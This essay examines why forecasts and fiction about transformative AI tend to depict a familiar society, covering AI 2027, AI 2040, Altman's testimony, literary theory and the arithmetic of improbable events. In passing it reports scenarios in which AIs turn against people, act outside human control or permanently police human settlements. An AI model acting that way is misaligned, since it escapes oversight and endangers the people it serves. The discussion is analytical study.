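AI Futures Project is a clearer case, because its team has no AI product to sell and wants governments to restrict AI far more than they do. In a Lawfare interview, Kokotajlo said the team presents its recommendations as a story because many ambitious plans prove unworkable once someone works out how to carry them out, so writing a plan year by year also tests it. The team gave *AI 2040* first to a news outlet read in Washington, as Axios' *First look* (2026) notes.

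Scott Alexander writes in his Astral Codex Ten introduction to the scenario that the team took the division of outer space out of the main text because it worried that discussing which type of auction should decide who gets how many galaxies would put off "fancy Washington policymakers". An earlier draft called the recommended speed of AI progress the "Golden Path", until "the more dignified team members" removed the reference. Alexander is not listed as a co-author, partly because he wrote less of this scenario than of *AI 2027* and partly so that he could discuss it freely with "less PR blowback". Even in his own post, he mentions dangers that he won't name because readers would call them implausible.

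He was also warned against the term "UBI", short for universal basic income. Alexander doesn't say who warned him or why, but somebody probably feared that officials would recognise the idea and reject it for reasons they already had. Politicians have argued about basic income for decades, so the worry can't have been that it sounded like science fiction. The scenario calls the payment a "citizen's dividend", which sounds like a return on something that citizens own. The new name partly reflects a real difference, because the payment rises with the production of computing power instead of covering a fixed set of basic needs. But officials are still being asked to support a regular payment to everyone, whatever they do.

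The material about space, which deals with who will own nearly everything, is still available in an epilogue and a supplement on space governance. In the epilogue, people receive claims on resources in space and can trade them for property on Earth. Those who were rich before AGI can therefore buy other people's galaxies, which creates a permanent underclass, though one that is rich by 2026 standards. The epilogue also suggests possibly reserving 10% of resources for people who behaved altruistically. The supplement discusses making people wait before they can sell their claims, and distributing the resources in stages, with a tenth now, another tenth in a century and another in a millennium.

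Somebody would have to enforce these property rights across light-years. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* quotes the supplement's suggestion that every probe sent to colonise another star system might carry a "nightwatchman", a superintelligent AI that stops colonists from seizing what belongs to others. Forethought develops this into a system that nobody in any inhabited star system could challenge. In the main text of *AI 2040*, presidents still make everyday policy after 2040, but the supplement describes a possible future in which AI systems permanently police human settlements, so presidents may not have the last word.

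One reader of the epilogue objected that if people believe what they own when AGI arrives will determine their share of the universe, they have a reason to grab as much as possible beforehand and to fight safety measures that might delay the payoff. The supplement notes a similar danger. A policymaker could reasonably want to know about it before endorsing the plan, even if an auction of galaxies sounds absurd. The same reader worried that officials who see permanent inequality described as tolerable will become more willing to accept it, but granted that moving the material out of the main text makes this less likely. The team had good reason to expect the subject to distract people, but the officials it was trying not to lose are the least likely to read a supplement.

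It isn't clear that the editing achieved much. In a forum thread about the AI Futures Project scenario, a commenter called huw suspected that much of it was still too "out there" for people who work in ordinary politics. Another commenter guessed that politicians' staff read such documents, and that publishing them makes officials more likely to ask the writers for advice. Vice President Vance read the team's previous scenario, even though it ended in either human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. The fear of putting off officials in Washington may therefore be exaggerated, though Vance is only one reader and others may have stopped early because the scenario seemed too strange.

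A consultant whom the team paid to criticise the scenario raised a deeper problem with limiting it to what seems politically possible. *AI 2040* has humanity hand some powers over to AI systems in 2040, two years after AI safety research becomes a proper science. The consultant could not tell whether the team considered this the best future it could imagine, the most realistic of the good ones, or the one people could most easily be persuaded to aim for. They wanted a much slower handover, because ordinary people could not understand and consent to one so quickly. If the team chose this pace because it thought officials would reject anything slower, it may have made slower plans harder to propose, since even prominent safety advocates now appear to want rapid progress. The consultant had advised removing every date after the agreement between the United States and China.

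The consultant also thought the scenario gives too little weight to politics inside each country. Long before superintelligence, Republicans may fear that AI companies will censor them, Democrats may fear the power of technology billionaires, and China's leaders may fear losing control of their own population. All of them might then become cautious without a treaty. A reader commenting under the AI Futures Project announcement asked why no American government in the scenario takes over the AI companies, given how unpopular they are and how much legal power the government has. Private ownership of AI companies is thus another assumption that the scenario holds fixed. It makes the plan look less drastic to officials who dislike nationalisation, though nothing suggests that the team kept it to please anyone.

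### Making existing law look adequate

Depicting a recognizable future society supports light regulation only if the reader also assumes that society will stay recognizable without new rules. In *AI 2040*, elected leaders keep their jobs because their governments imposed a strict international regime in time. An official who likes that outcome has a reason to regulate more. We therefore need to look at what an author asks for as well as what the author depicts, and we can do so with Altman's two best-known appearances before the US Senate.

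In May 2023 he testified to a Judiciary subcommittee that was considering rules for AI. He told senators to think of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, as a tool and not a creature, and said that such systems were good at tasks rather than whole jobs. He expected a significant effect on employment but thought the jobs that followed would be better. The society he described was recognizable, but he asked for a lot of new law. He proposed safety standards, independent audits and a federal agency that would license AI systems above a certain level of capability and could revoke those licences.

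One exchange in that hearing shows how easily a conversation with officials can turn from extinction to more familiar worries. Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted Altman's old warning that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal supposed that Altman might have had jobs in mind, and asked about his biggest nightmare. Altman answered about jobs. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist testifying beside him, pointed out that Altman's worst fear was not employment and that he had not yet named it. Altman then said his worst fear was that the industry would cause significant harm to the world. Two weeks later he signed the statement that named extinction. He may have been avoiding the word in front of senators, or he may just have followed Blumenthal, who had brought up jobs first.

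At a Senate Commerce Committee hearing in May 2025 about winning the AI race, Altman compared AI to the internet and said it might be bigger. He wanted a single, light-touch federal framework instead of fifty sets of state rules, and said it would be disastrous to require government approval before companies release powerful systems. Two years earlier, he had proposed a licensing agency that would have imposed a very similar requirement.

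Altman's requests had nearly reversed, but he still described a future that senators would find familiar, so that description can't explain the change. His consistency also weakens Zvi's suspicion that *The Gentle Singularity*, which appeared a month after the second hearing, was a plea to be left unregulated. The timing fits, but Altman was already saying reassuring things about jobs when he was asking for licences.

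The reversal has several other possible explanations. The 2023 hearing was about how to regulate AI and the 2025 hearing was about how to beat China, so the committees encouraged different answers. A new administration had withdrawn its predecessor's executive order on AI, and witnesses tend to request policies that have a chance of being adopted. The Chinese company DeepSeek had just released a model that made America's lead look smaller. State legislatures were considering a large number of AI bills, and even a company that accepts strict rules would rather follow one set than fifty. Altman may also have changed his mind after two years in which hundreds of millions of people used ChatGPT without a catastrophe. OpenAI's growing commercial stake could have influenced him too, though his first position could also have served the company's interests, because a large company can obtain licences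 more easily than a new rival can. The hearings alone don't show which of these mattered most.

In writing from January 2026, Amodei predicts that AI will eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, and calls for progressive taxation, possibly aimed at the outsize profits he expects AI companies to make (Fortune, 2026). He warns billionaires that if they don't support a good version of the tax, they will get a bad one "designed by a mob". His forecast doesn't show that existing law is adequate, but his remedy is a tax that a legislature would pass and a revenue office would collect, so officials can take the warning seriously without imagining a different kind of state.

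## Writing a story that readers can follow

An author who isn't trying to calm the public or win over officials may still give the future a parliament and a job market, because they make the story easier to follow. Readers have to understand what the characters want, what they could lose and who is in their way. *Possible Worlds*, a handbook entry on a theory that literary scholars borrowed from logic, describes plot as the characters' attempts to bring the world closer to what they want or feel obliged to do. Readers understand at once when a character hopes for a promotion, because they know about bosses and salaries. If nobody in the story has a job, the author must first explain what people strive for instead.

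Institutions also depend on one another, so an author who changes one usually has to explain several. Someone who abolishes wages has to explain how people get food, then who decides which family lives by the sea, and then what the other families can do about it. Each answer takes space and gives the reader something new to disbelieve. In *Utopia links*, Karnofsky recommends a twelve-page story about people who exist as software, but he advises anyone unfamiliar with the idea to first read a footnote explaining how the story works, which few novelists can expect of their readers.

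### Starting as soon as possible

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superhuman AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. Part of the book is a story about an AI called Sable. They say in *Why did you pick this setup?*, a page on the book's website, that they chose their scenario because it was plausible and easy to write. They are uncertain whether such a situation will arise soon, but they started the story as early as possible so they wouldn't have to invent everything that happened before a later date. Those inventions would have distracted readers and added more chances to be wrong.

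They expect the real future to be deeply strange and full of details that would strain belief in a story. Their own story is therefore "more plausible, and thus less realistic". Leaving out the strange details makes it easier for readers to accept but less like the future they expect.

Their example is a person who goes back to 1925 and tries to describe modern life, including problems such as obesity and social media. Most people then had never listened to the radio, driven a car or seen a refrigerator. To explain obesity, the visitor would first have to describe farm machinery, factory-made snacks and jobs that people do sitting down. A listener who thinks of the poor as hungry would then have to accept that in rich countries poor people are often heavier than rich people. Social media would take even longer. The visitor would have to describe computers, pocket-sized telephones and companies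 that give away a service to sell advertising before explaining why a photograph could make a teenager cry.

A visitor from today who wanted to hold the attention of a listener in 1925 might say that couples still quarrel about money and parents still worry about exams. The listener would go home imagining 1925 with better machines, even though everything the visitor said was true and none of it was meant to soothe. The subjects that are easiest to explain are mostly those that have changed least, so an author who chooses subjects for ease will make even a century of enormous change look familiar.

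Yudkowsky and Soares count invented details as chances to be wrong, but familiar details carry the same risk. If a senator telephones a journalist in a story set in 2060, the author has assumed that senators, telephones and journalists will still exist. Few readers will notice that these are predictions, so an author who cuts the strange details removes only the errors that readers would have noticed. The risk is small in a story that begins next year, when most institutions will still exist, but it grows the further ahead the author goes. Yudkowsky and Soares never had to describe family life afterwards because their story leads to ruin, but optimists can't avoid the problem that way.

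### Characters who are smarter than their author

An author can patiently explain an unfamiliar custom, but a mind far more capable than the author's is harder to portray. Vernor Vinge, who became one of the best-known science-fiction writers on this subject, ran into this problem as a teenager. In *The Collected Stories of Vernor Vinge*, he recalls that in 1962 he planned a story about the first man with a direct link between his mind and a computer. His younger sister found the plot dull, except for the part about a chimpanzee that scientists would experiment on first. He wrote the chimpanzee's story, "Bookworm, Run!", and put off the man's. The chimpanzee can look up everything in the American government's files, but readers can easily understand him because he has the emotional maturity of a nine-year-old and runs away with his favourite books wrapped in a bedsheet.

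Vinge never wrote the story about the man. When he tried something similar, the editor John Campbell rejected it with the words "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Arbital's *Vinge's Law* reproduces Vinge's account and the moral he drew, which was to keep superhuman characters offstage or show them as children or in disguise. Yudkowsky later rephrased this as a law that characters cannot be significantly smarter than their authors, because an author would need to be that smart to know what the character would think.

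Authors can make a character seem somewhat smarter than themselves. They can spend months on a puzzle that the character solves in seconds, hide a useful object in an earlier chapter, or simply decide that a clever-sounding plan works. But they can't work out what a much greater mind would do. Arbital compares this to playing chess against the computer Deep Blue. You could be fairly sure that it would win, but if you could predict its every move, you could play just as well yourself. In the same spirit, Yudkowsky and Soares try to make clear that Sable has many ways to succeed and that their story arbitrarily follows one.

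In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) expected technology to produce greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030, and reported that writers who tried to extrapolate carefully were running into "an opaque wall across the future". In notes he added in 2003, he wrote that science-fiction writers have a "bag of tricks" for denying that superhuman machines are possible or for keeping them away from the plot. These tricks tend to produce a recognizable society as a side effect, because they leave only people to write about, and those people mostly do what people do now.

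Vinge's wall explains why an author might not describe society after transformative AI, but it gives no reason to expect that society to still have elections. Similarly, a chess player who can't predict Deep Blue's next move still expects it to move a piece.

### What readers fill in

Readers supply much of the familiar society themselves. They imagine a fictional world as being as much like the real one as the text allows, a rule that the literary theorist Marie-Laure Ryan calls the principle of minimal departure. They picture a winged horse as an ordinary horse with wings. Ryan points out in *Possible Worlds and Cognition* that nobody imagines Charles Bovary with one leg, because Flaubert would have mentioned it.

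Ryan's principle builds on a definition by the philosopher David Lewis, who considers all the possible worlds in which somebody tells the story as known fact. A statement that the story leaves unsaid is true in it if at least one of those worlds where the statement holds is more like our world, on balance, than any where it doesn't. Lewis's second version compares these worlds instead with the world as the story's original community believed it to be. *Little Red Riding Hood* therefore has no computers in it, because that community didn't believe the world contained any.

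The following invented passage shows how the principle works:

> Ines closed the bakery at noon. Machines made all the bread the city needed, and she baked only because she liked the company. On the tram she and her daughter argued about whether the girl, who would probably live to three hundred, was old enough to have her ears pierced.

The passage doesn't mention government, but a reader in a democracy who had to say who runs the city would probably suggest a mayor and a council. Ryan describes an innkeeper in *Don Quixote* who reasons in the same way. Don Quixote won't pay for his room because the knights in his books never carry money, and the innkeeper answers that the authors left money out because it was too obvious to mention. A modern reader infers a transport department from trams much as the innkeeper infers money from inns. But the passage would be just as true if a single AI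 system had run the city for eighty years without asking anyone, or if a company owned it.

Suppose the author adds that the tram stopped, as it did every day, while the city asked the passengers what they wanted. Readers will want to know who is asking, whether the answers are binding and what became of the council. The author has to interrupt the argument about earrings to explain, and one who only wanted to write about a mother and daughter will probably delete the sentence.

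Some theorists think that readers fill in much less. Lubomír Doležel holds that fictional worlds have gaps, so there is no fact about how many children Lady Macbeth had. On this view, Ines's city has no particular form of government. Richard Walsh objects that readers draw only the inferences that seem relevant to the story. Ryan replies that her principle mainly rules out interpretations and doesn't require readers to picture every tax office. These theorists argue from literary examples, not experiments, so their arguments don't show how often readers of a forecast imagine a mayor. But a reader who never thinks about the government won't notice that the author has left it open, and so has no reason to stop assuming an ordinary one.

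Readers also fill in details based on what else they have read. Ryan notes that people expect dragons in a fairy tale because they know other fairy tales. A science-fiction enthusiast might therefore imagine an AI running Ines's city, while an official might imagine a mayor.

Whichever theory is right about novels, minimal departure is a poor way to forecast. Readers have to start from something, and *There is no such thing as pure fiction* (Mikkonen, 2011) examines the principle as an explanation of why no fiction can undermine all our assumptions about the actual world. But the principle selects the world most similar to ours, whereas a forecaster wants the one most likely to follow from the changes. A city where machines do all the necessary work but the council is unchanged resembles ours more closely than one where the council has disappeared, but it may still be less likely. If people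 no longer pay taxes out of wages, for example, a council may need other revenue and may answer to different people.

### Why utopias put readers off

Writers who want readers to like the future they describe have another reason to keep it close to the present. Karnofsky argues in *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly* that descriptions of a much better world tend to sound dull, homogeneous and alien. They sound dull because people get much of their satisfaction, and many of their jokes, from conflict and difficulty. They sound homogeneous because a specific way of life appeals to only a small part of the population, and a writer who describes one seems to impose it on everybody. They sound alien because people value many things about their lives that they could not easily list, and feel something is missing when those things are gone.

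He gives the example of *Walden Two*, a novel about a planned community. In an encyclopedia summary he read, its members work four hours a day and have plenty of time for music and tennis. Each sentence struck him as an improvement on life today, yet he pictured fake smiles and a vague pressure not to complain. When he reached the communal child-rearing and the taboo on personal thanks, the community sounded to him almost exactly like *Brave New World*.

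Karnofsky also surveyed several hundred people about the most appealing utopias he had found and some he wrote himself. All averaged below 4 on a five-point scale. In the highest-rated one, people could do whatever they wanted as long as they didn't interfere with anyone else, and everyone was rich enough to afford it. The description gave little detail about how people lived, so readers could imagine keeping whatever they liked about their present lives. But Karnofsky thinks such an abstract description is too hard to picture to be compelling.

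Single improvements scored much higher than complete societies. Karnofsky's *Visualizing Utopia* reports averages of 4.5 or more for "no one goes hungry" and for the absence of violent conflict. The survey was informal, and a complete society gives people more to dislike than a single improvement does, even if nothing in it is strange. The scores therefore don't show that unfamiliarity put people off.

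An easy way to write an optimistic story is to take today's world, remove the things that nearly everyone hates and leave the rest alone. Karnofsky's most cautious utopia is exactly like the present except that cancer does not exist. He admits it isn't inspiring, but hardly anyone would object to it. Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* similarly describes a world that has much less disease and poverty but still has democracies. He could have chosen this picture to keep people reading, to win them over to AI, or because those are the problems he most expects AI to reduce.

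Karnofsky does not conclude that radically different societies would be bad to live in. He thinks many things about modern life would horrify someone from 300 years ago, but that someone who lived through the changes gradually might feel fine about them. A story presents all the changes at once, before readers can get used to them. So if readers recoil from an unfamiliar future, that is weak evidence about whether it will happen or whether the people in it will mind.

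### Novels that change society anyway

Most science fiction doesn't test whether readers can follow a deeply changed society. The philosopher Heath (2017) writes in *Why the Culture Wins* that the genre usually combines advanced technology with archaic social structures. *Dune* has an emperor and warring noble houses, and Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* series borrows the fall of Rome. Heath finds this sociologically naive, because a feudal society could not produce energy weapons, and such weapons would undermine feudalism.

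Readers follow *Dune* easily because they know about emperors from history and fantasy novels. The society in a story has to be familiar to readers, but it doesn't have to be their own. An author's need to be understood therefore explains why so many writers borrow a familiar society, but not why those writing about transformative AI so often borrow today's.

Heath's exception is Iain M. Banks, whose novels about the Culture change most of the institutions that other writers keep. Nobody there has to work, and AI systems known as Minds make all the important decisions. There is no criminal justice system. Instead, a drone follows anyone who commits a serious crime and stops them from doing it again. In *A few notes on The Culture*, Banks adds that labour has become indistinguishable from play, and that people can change sex over about a year by willing it.

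Most of what remains familiar is in the characters themselves. They joke, throw parties and play games, and Banks writes that people "hate to feel useless". The Culture's Contact branch interferes in other civilisations to help the side that shares the Culture's values, and its good works let people at home feel vicariously useful. Those values are familiar too. The New Atlantis' *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks* describes the Culture's philosophy as liberalism on the largest possible scale.

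Banks also made the Culture easier to write about. Karnofsky observes that most of the action takes place among hostile and much less utopian civilisations, where there are still wars to fight and rulers to overthrow. *Consider Phlebas* follows Horza, who fights against the Culture and despises its lack of seriousness. Banks set the stories in a period when people had returned, "probably temporarily", to a more classical relationship with machines and their own genes. In other periods, they lived mostly in virtual worlds or split into physically different sub-species. He explained much of the politics and economics in his separate essay, where the explanation didn't interrupt a plot.

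In Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, excerpted as *Orphanogenesis* (Egan, 1997), many of the main characters are software and have never had bodies. When two of them learn that a burst of gamma rays is about to hit the Earth, they go to warn the people who still have biological bodies, who are suspicious and don't believe them. Readers may need many pages to understand what these characters are, but they can understand a warning that nobody believes without any help. *Attempting Immortality* (Farnell, 2000) quotes a passage from Egan's *Permutation City* about a man who may have rebuilt his own mind, in which a woman wonders "how much of the man she'd known remained". Anyone whose friend has changed would understand her worry, even though the technology is strange.

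Ryan's principle helps explain what Banks and Egan kept. She argues that even Martians and elves must pursue their interests and avoid harm much as we do, or readers could not make sense of their actions. Authors therefore have little freedom to change motives such as loyalty, curiosity and fear, but a good deal of freedom to change institutions such as parliaments and wages. Banks and Egan show that changing these institutions is possible, though not that it is easy, since both are unusually inventive and have patient readers. So the need for a story readers can follow is only a partial excuse for leaving institutions unchanged.

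### Why essays have more freedom

Vinge is a useful comparison because he wrote about superhuman minds in both fiction and nonfiction. He could not write the story of the amplified human, but his 1993 essay describes minds that copy and merge pieces of themselves, and a self-awareness that grows or shrinks to suit the problem at hand. He concludes that such an era would be too different to fit our ideas of good and evil. In an essay, he didn't need to invent a character who lived like this or decide what the character did in the morning. When he reached the period just after superhuman intelligence arrives, he could write that he had only analogies to offer.

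Essayists can also leave a question open. If the heroine of a novel buys lunch, the novelist has to decide how she pays, or let readers assume that she uses money. An essayist has no plot to protect and can write that nobody knows what will replace wages, as Amodei nearly does. So when an essayist describes ordinary careers and elections, the demands of storytelling explain little of that choice, and the author's beliefs or motives have to explain more.

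Essayists also face some of the pressure to depict a recognizable society. Karnofsky recoiled from *Walden Two* while reading a plain summary, so an essayist can put readers off in the same way. Essays also have limited room for explanation.

Scenarios that go year by year, such as *AI 2040*, are closer to novels, because they have to put somebody in charge every year. But *AI 2040* still eliminates most jobs and explains what people live on instead. Replacing the president would also have required an explanation, so the story format alone can't account for why the scenario keeps the president but not the jobs.

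## Why the most likely storyline looks too ordinary

An author with no audience to calm and no plot to protect can still describe a future that is too normal by building the story step by step and always choosing the most likely next event. In almost any month, a stock-market collapse or a war between great powers is less likely than not. The most likely storyline therefore contains neither, even if its author is nearly certain that something of the kind will happen eventually.

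### How the team wrote AI 2027

The AI Futures Project worked in roughly this way on its April 2025 forecast. Eli Lifland wrote a first draft in early 2024 with some help from Daniel Kokotajlo, and Thomas Larsen joined them about six months later. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) explain in *AI 2027* that they kept asking "what would happen next". They wrote the period up to mid-2025, then the following one, and so on until they reached an ending, without aiming for a particular one. Then they threw the story away and started again, many times. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out a scenario, and on comments from over 100 people, according to the method notes in BMann Consulting's *AI 2027*.

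Lifland described the weakness of this approach in the interview that AXRP published in August 2026. Suppose you think there is a 3% chance each month of something "super crazy", he said, but every month you write that it doesn't happen, because it probably won't. You end up with too few crazy things. The team tried to avoid this, but he thinks it probably didn't go far enough and maybe should have "sampled more crazy things happening". He added that any specific event the team put in would be very unlikely, which would give "more ammo for critics". He didn't say that fear of critics had decided what went into the story, but it would also have favored leaving such events out.

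*AI 2027* is too ordinary in this sense, even though its AIs become superintelligent within three years and, in the ending the team thought more likely, kill almost everyone in 2030. These events follow from a trend in AI capabilities that the team expected to continue. A step-by-step method keeps events that a trend makes likely and leaves out those that could happen in any month but probably won't happen in this one. As a result, the technology changes dramatically, while markets and governments have fewer accidents than the forecaster expects.

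*Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) finds that the technical forecasts in Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like* (2021), held up, but that the political, geopolitical and cultural ones mostly didn't. This may be because forecasters have trend lines to follow for computing power and few for politics. The failed forecasts weren't necessarily too tame.

### The arithmetic of a 3% chance

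If each month has a 3% chance of an extreme event, independent of the other months, the chance that *n* months all pass without one is 0.97 to the power *n*. The expected number of events, averaged over many possible futures, is 0.03 times *n*.

| Length of story | Chance of no extreme event | Expected number of events | Most likely number of events |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 months | 69% | 0.36 | 0 |
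| 60 months | 16% | 1.8 | 1 |
| 120 months | 2.6% | 3.6 | 3 |

An author with these beliefs who writes about ten uneventful years would give that story a 2.6% chance of happening, but no other single story is more likely. A story with one event in, say, March of the fourth year requires 119 quiet months and one month in which the 3% chance comes up, so its probability is about 0.08%, or 32 times lower. A story with three events in three named months has a probability below one in a million. But there are 280,840 ways to place three events among 120 months, and together they have a probability of 21%, about eight times that of the quiet decade.

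The storyline also depends on the length of the steps, which may be what Lifland meant when he said that the answer depends on the level of abstraction. A writer who picks the most likely outcome for each month includes no extreme events. If the same writer used two-year steps without changing any beliefs, each step would have a 52% chance of at least one extreme event, so the storyline would include at least five in a decade.

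Real accidents aren't independent, since a war over Taiwan would probably also crash the stock market. Suppose instead that the coming decade is equally likely to be calm, with a 1% chance of an extreme event each month, or turbulent, with a 5% chance. The expected number over ten years is still 3.6, but the chance of none rises from 2.6% to 15%, because the events are concentrated in the turbulent decades. Clustering makes an uneventful story easier to believe. But it also makes further accidents more likely after the first, so an author who adds a single crash for realism and then goes back to quiet months has probably still included too few accidents.

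An author can make the same mistake about the parts of society that stay familiar. For example, an author might give elected government, paid work, today's households, today's pastimes and human control over big decisions each an 80% chance of surviving transformative AI. If the five are independent, the chance that all of them survive is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. This is still the most likely combination, four times as likely as losing only paid work. So the author sincerely depicts a fully recognizable society while believing that the odds are about two to one against it. The five are probably linked, which would raise the 33%, but never above 80%.

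### A forecast without accidents

Max Harms criticised *AI 2027* for this soon after it came out. In *Thoughts on AI 2027*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) but giving only Harms's own views, Harms praises the scenario but calls it "unrealistically smooth". The real world has tariffs on computer chips, terrorist attacks, invasions and chief executives who turn out to be criminals. Harms writes that adding a few strange events would have made the story's level of strangeness more realistic but its details less so, because those particular events probably won't happen. Harms likens the method to the planning fallacy, people's habit of underestimating how long a project will take because they imagine every stage going to plan.

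Accidents also shift dates, mostly later. A hardware breakthrough could speed AI up, but Harms argues that a war or firm regulation could slow it down by more. The most likely year for an event can therefore be earlier than the median, the year by which it has an even chance of having happened. In November 2025 Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote in an added note that 2027 had been their most likely year for AGI and that their medians were somewhat later.

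Harms predicted that people would look back on the scenario as too fast. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) measured progress on their quantitative forecasts at about 65% of the predicted pace and judged most of their qualitative forecasts to be on pace. They raised the 65% figure to 75% in July 2026 as more data came in. The slower quantitative progress fits Harms's prediction, but it doesn't show that accidents caused the delay.

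Some of what Harms thinks is missing would change society more than a market crash would. Harms expects more AIs acting outside anyone's control, and more confusion and anger over whether AIs are people. Harms thinks part of the public might plausibly believe by September 2027 that AIs deserve rights. A writer who considers only what is most likely to happen next month could easily leave that belief out as well.

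### Why added detail persuades

Psychologists have found that people are bad at judging how improbable a long series of likely steps is, and that added detail can make them worse at it. An overly smooth story therefore does more harm than it would if readers could sense how improbable it is.

The probability that two things are both true can't be higher than the probability that one of them is. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, showed how readily people break this rule. They told 142 undergraduates about Linda, a bright, outspoken philosophy graduate who had cared deeply about discrimination as a student, and asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. 85% chose the second answer, which can't be more probable because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. People judged the answers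 by how well they fit Linda's description, and the feminist one fit better. Tversky and Kahneman called this mistake the conjunction fallacy.

It also affects forecasts. In 1982 one group of students estimated the chance that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than 1,000 people in the following year, and their average answer was 2.2%. Another group estimated the chance that an earthquake in California would cause such a flood. Their average was 3.1%, although an earthquake there is only one of many possible causes.

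Expertise didn't help. Tversky and Kahneman put similar questions to 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group gave a complete break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union an average probability of 0.14%. Another group gave 0.47% to a Russian invasion of Poland together with such a break. The second group had a story to judge, because the invasion supplied a cause for the break.

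Tversky and Kahneman designed their problems to produce errors, so the figures don't show how often people make such errors in ordinary life. The error rate also depends on wording. When they asked students what percentage of men had had heart attacks, and what percentage were over 55 and had had heart attacks, 65% gave the second a higher figure. When they asked how many men out of 100 instead, only 25% did.

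They also warned that scenarios favour an outcome reached by "a sequence of likely steps" over an equally probable one that can come about in many unlikely ways. They compared the success of a plan with the failure of a careful one. A society that stays recognizable through ten quiet years is like the successful plan. Readers will tend to underrate the chance that some crisis or other transforms society, just as they underrate the chance that a careful plan fails, because no single crisis seems likely.

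### Marcus's multiplication

In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus used this research to criticize the forecast, which he called "a house of improbable longshots". The forecast reminded him of Linda, because people love vivid scenarios but are poor at estimating how likely they are. He supposed that the story needed eight conditions to hold, gave each a 5% chance, which he considered generous, and treated them as independent for simplicity. The chance that all eight hold is then 0.05⁸, or about 4 in 100 billion.

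The tiny result depends heavily on assuming that the conditions are independent. If the first condition had a 5% chance, and each of the other seven had an 80% chance once the earlier ones had come true, the total would be about 1%. Many of the conditions in *AI 2027* are linked in this way, since an AI that does research better than people makes the next AI easier to build. The multiplication also gives the chance of this exact story, and an equally detailed story in which AI disappoints everyone and offices carry on as before would come out close to zero as well.

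Marcus's argument about dates is much better. He argues that if any one step arrives late, every later step is delayed too, so the scenario almost certainly underestimates how much time is left. Harms wrote something close to this. Marcus also complains that the team gave no probabilities for other scenarios, so readers can't tell how much weight to put on this one.

Lifland accepts that details such as the AIs' exact goals are improbable. He says the team tried to write what it thought most likely on the large questions, such as timing, whether the AIs would turn against people, and how much governments would get involved. Leaving the details vague would have made the account more likely to be true, but given other people less to dispute or build on.

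A few weeks after publishing *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project released a round-up of reactions to it. One writer, Yitzi, had imagined a stock-market crash, a conflict over Taiwan and public protests delaying the rapid improvement of AI into the next decade. The team replied that this could happen. If each shock has a 30% chance, each is too unlikely to include in the scenario, although at least one will probably occur.

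If the three shocks are independent, the chance of at least one is 66%, and the chance of all three, as in Yitzi's version, is under 3%. The chance of none is 34%, which is higher than the chance of any other combination, so leaving all three out did give the most likely storyline. But the reply concedes that a reader who takes the absence of such shocks as a prediction will probably be wrong.

### Putting the accidents back

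An author can let chance decide which events happen in a story. For an event with a 3% monthly chance, the author picks a random number from 1 to 100 for each month and includes the event if the number is 3 or lower. Over many stories, extreme events will then turn up as often as the author expects.

The author first needs a list of possible events with a probability for each, and most of the probabilities will be guesses. The author then has to work out the consequences of the events drawn. A war over Taiwan would change the supply of chips and therefore every later chapter, and Lifland recalls that even moving the existing story by a year or two would have taken a lot of effort. A single draw can also mislead, because at 3% a month, 16% of five-year stories will still have no extreme events, and readers who come across a randomly chosen coup may think the author is predicting it. The author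 may also be tempted to draw again until the events suit the argument, so it would help to publish the list and the draws.

Publishing several scenarios shows more clearly that the author doesn't expect one particular future. *AI 2027* has two endings partly because the team worried that a single ending would make them look more confident than they were. But the endings share the same events until late 2027, and both then lead to a deal between the United States and China. They differ in whether the American AIs turn against people, not in how many accidents happen. Even ten scenarios would all have too few accidents and surprises if each followed the most likely step every time.

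They would also take a lot of work. The team spent more than a year on *AI 2027*. It offered prizes for the best alternatives from other people, but Lifland found the entries less exciting than he had hoped. Some futures are hard to write convincingly. The team tried for a while to write an ending in which AI development slowed for much longer than a few months, but couldn't make the international politics realistic. Such a slowdown may be improbable, or it may need one of the surprises that a step-by-step method leaves out. In *AI 2040*, the team included such a slowdown by assuming that America acts wisely.

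It would be easier to decide first how many accidents to include, without specifying what they are. An author who expects about two in five years could write that some crisis, perhaps a war or a crash, set the government back a year, and then continue the story. Critics would have no specific event to attack. But readers would have less to picture, and the author could avoid working out how the crisis affected wages, elections and families.

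## Commercial interest

A company that sells AI has to persuade investors that the technology will change the economy enormously, and customers that they can use it without upending their lives. It therefore has reasons to describe both a transformed society and a familiar one. Investors profit from upheaval if they own part of what causes it, and ambitious recruits want to work on something historic, but most customers, employers and voters want to keep the jobs, firms and governments they have.

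Anthropic's accounts show how much change investors may have to expect. In October 2026 the company filed an S-1, the registration statement that American law requires before a company first sells shares to the public, and amended it in November. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports from the amended version that Anthropic took in $17.0 billion in the third quarter and had committed to $895.4 billion of computing power. At that rate the commitments equal about thirteen years of revenue, so they make sense only if the company grows several times over. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the core business plan is to have AI systems build better AI systems, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this.

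A company may attract recruits by describing enormous danger as well as enormous promise. *Mikhail Samin's Shortform* alleges that Anthropic talks publicly about alignment in a way that attracts people who worry about it, but that its lobbyists sound much like OpenAI's when they discuss existential risk with officials. Outsiders can't check those private conversations, and Amodei's written testimony to the Senate counts against the allegation.

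One text can serve both investors and customers if it describes radical technology and familiar daily life, such as a future in which machines do a century of research in a decade and people still have weekends. *The Gentle Singularity* combines the two, as does an interview that Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, gave to WIRED in June 2023. He thought AI might be bigger than the industrial revolution, and he was "not at all worried" about AGI arriving.

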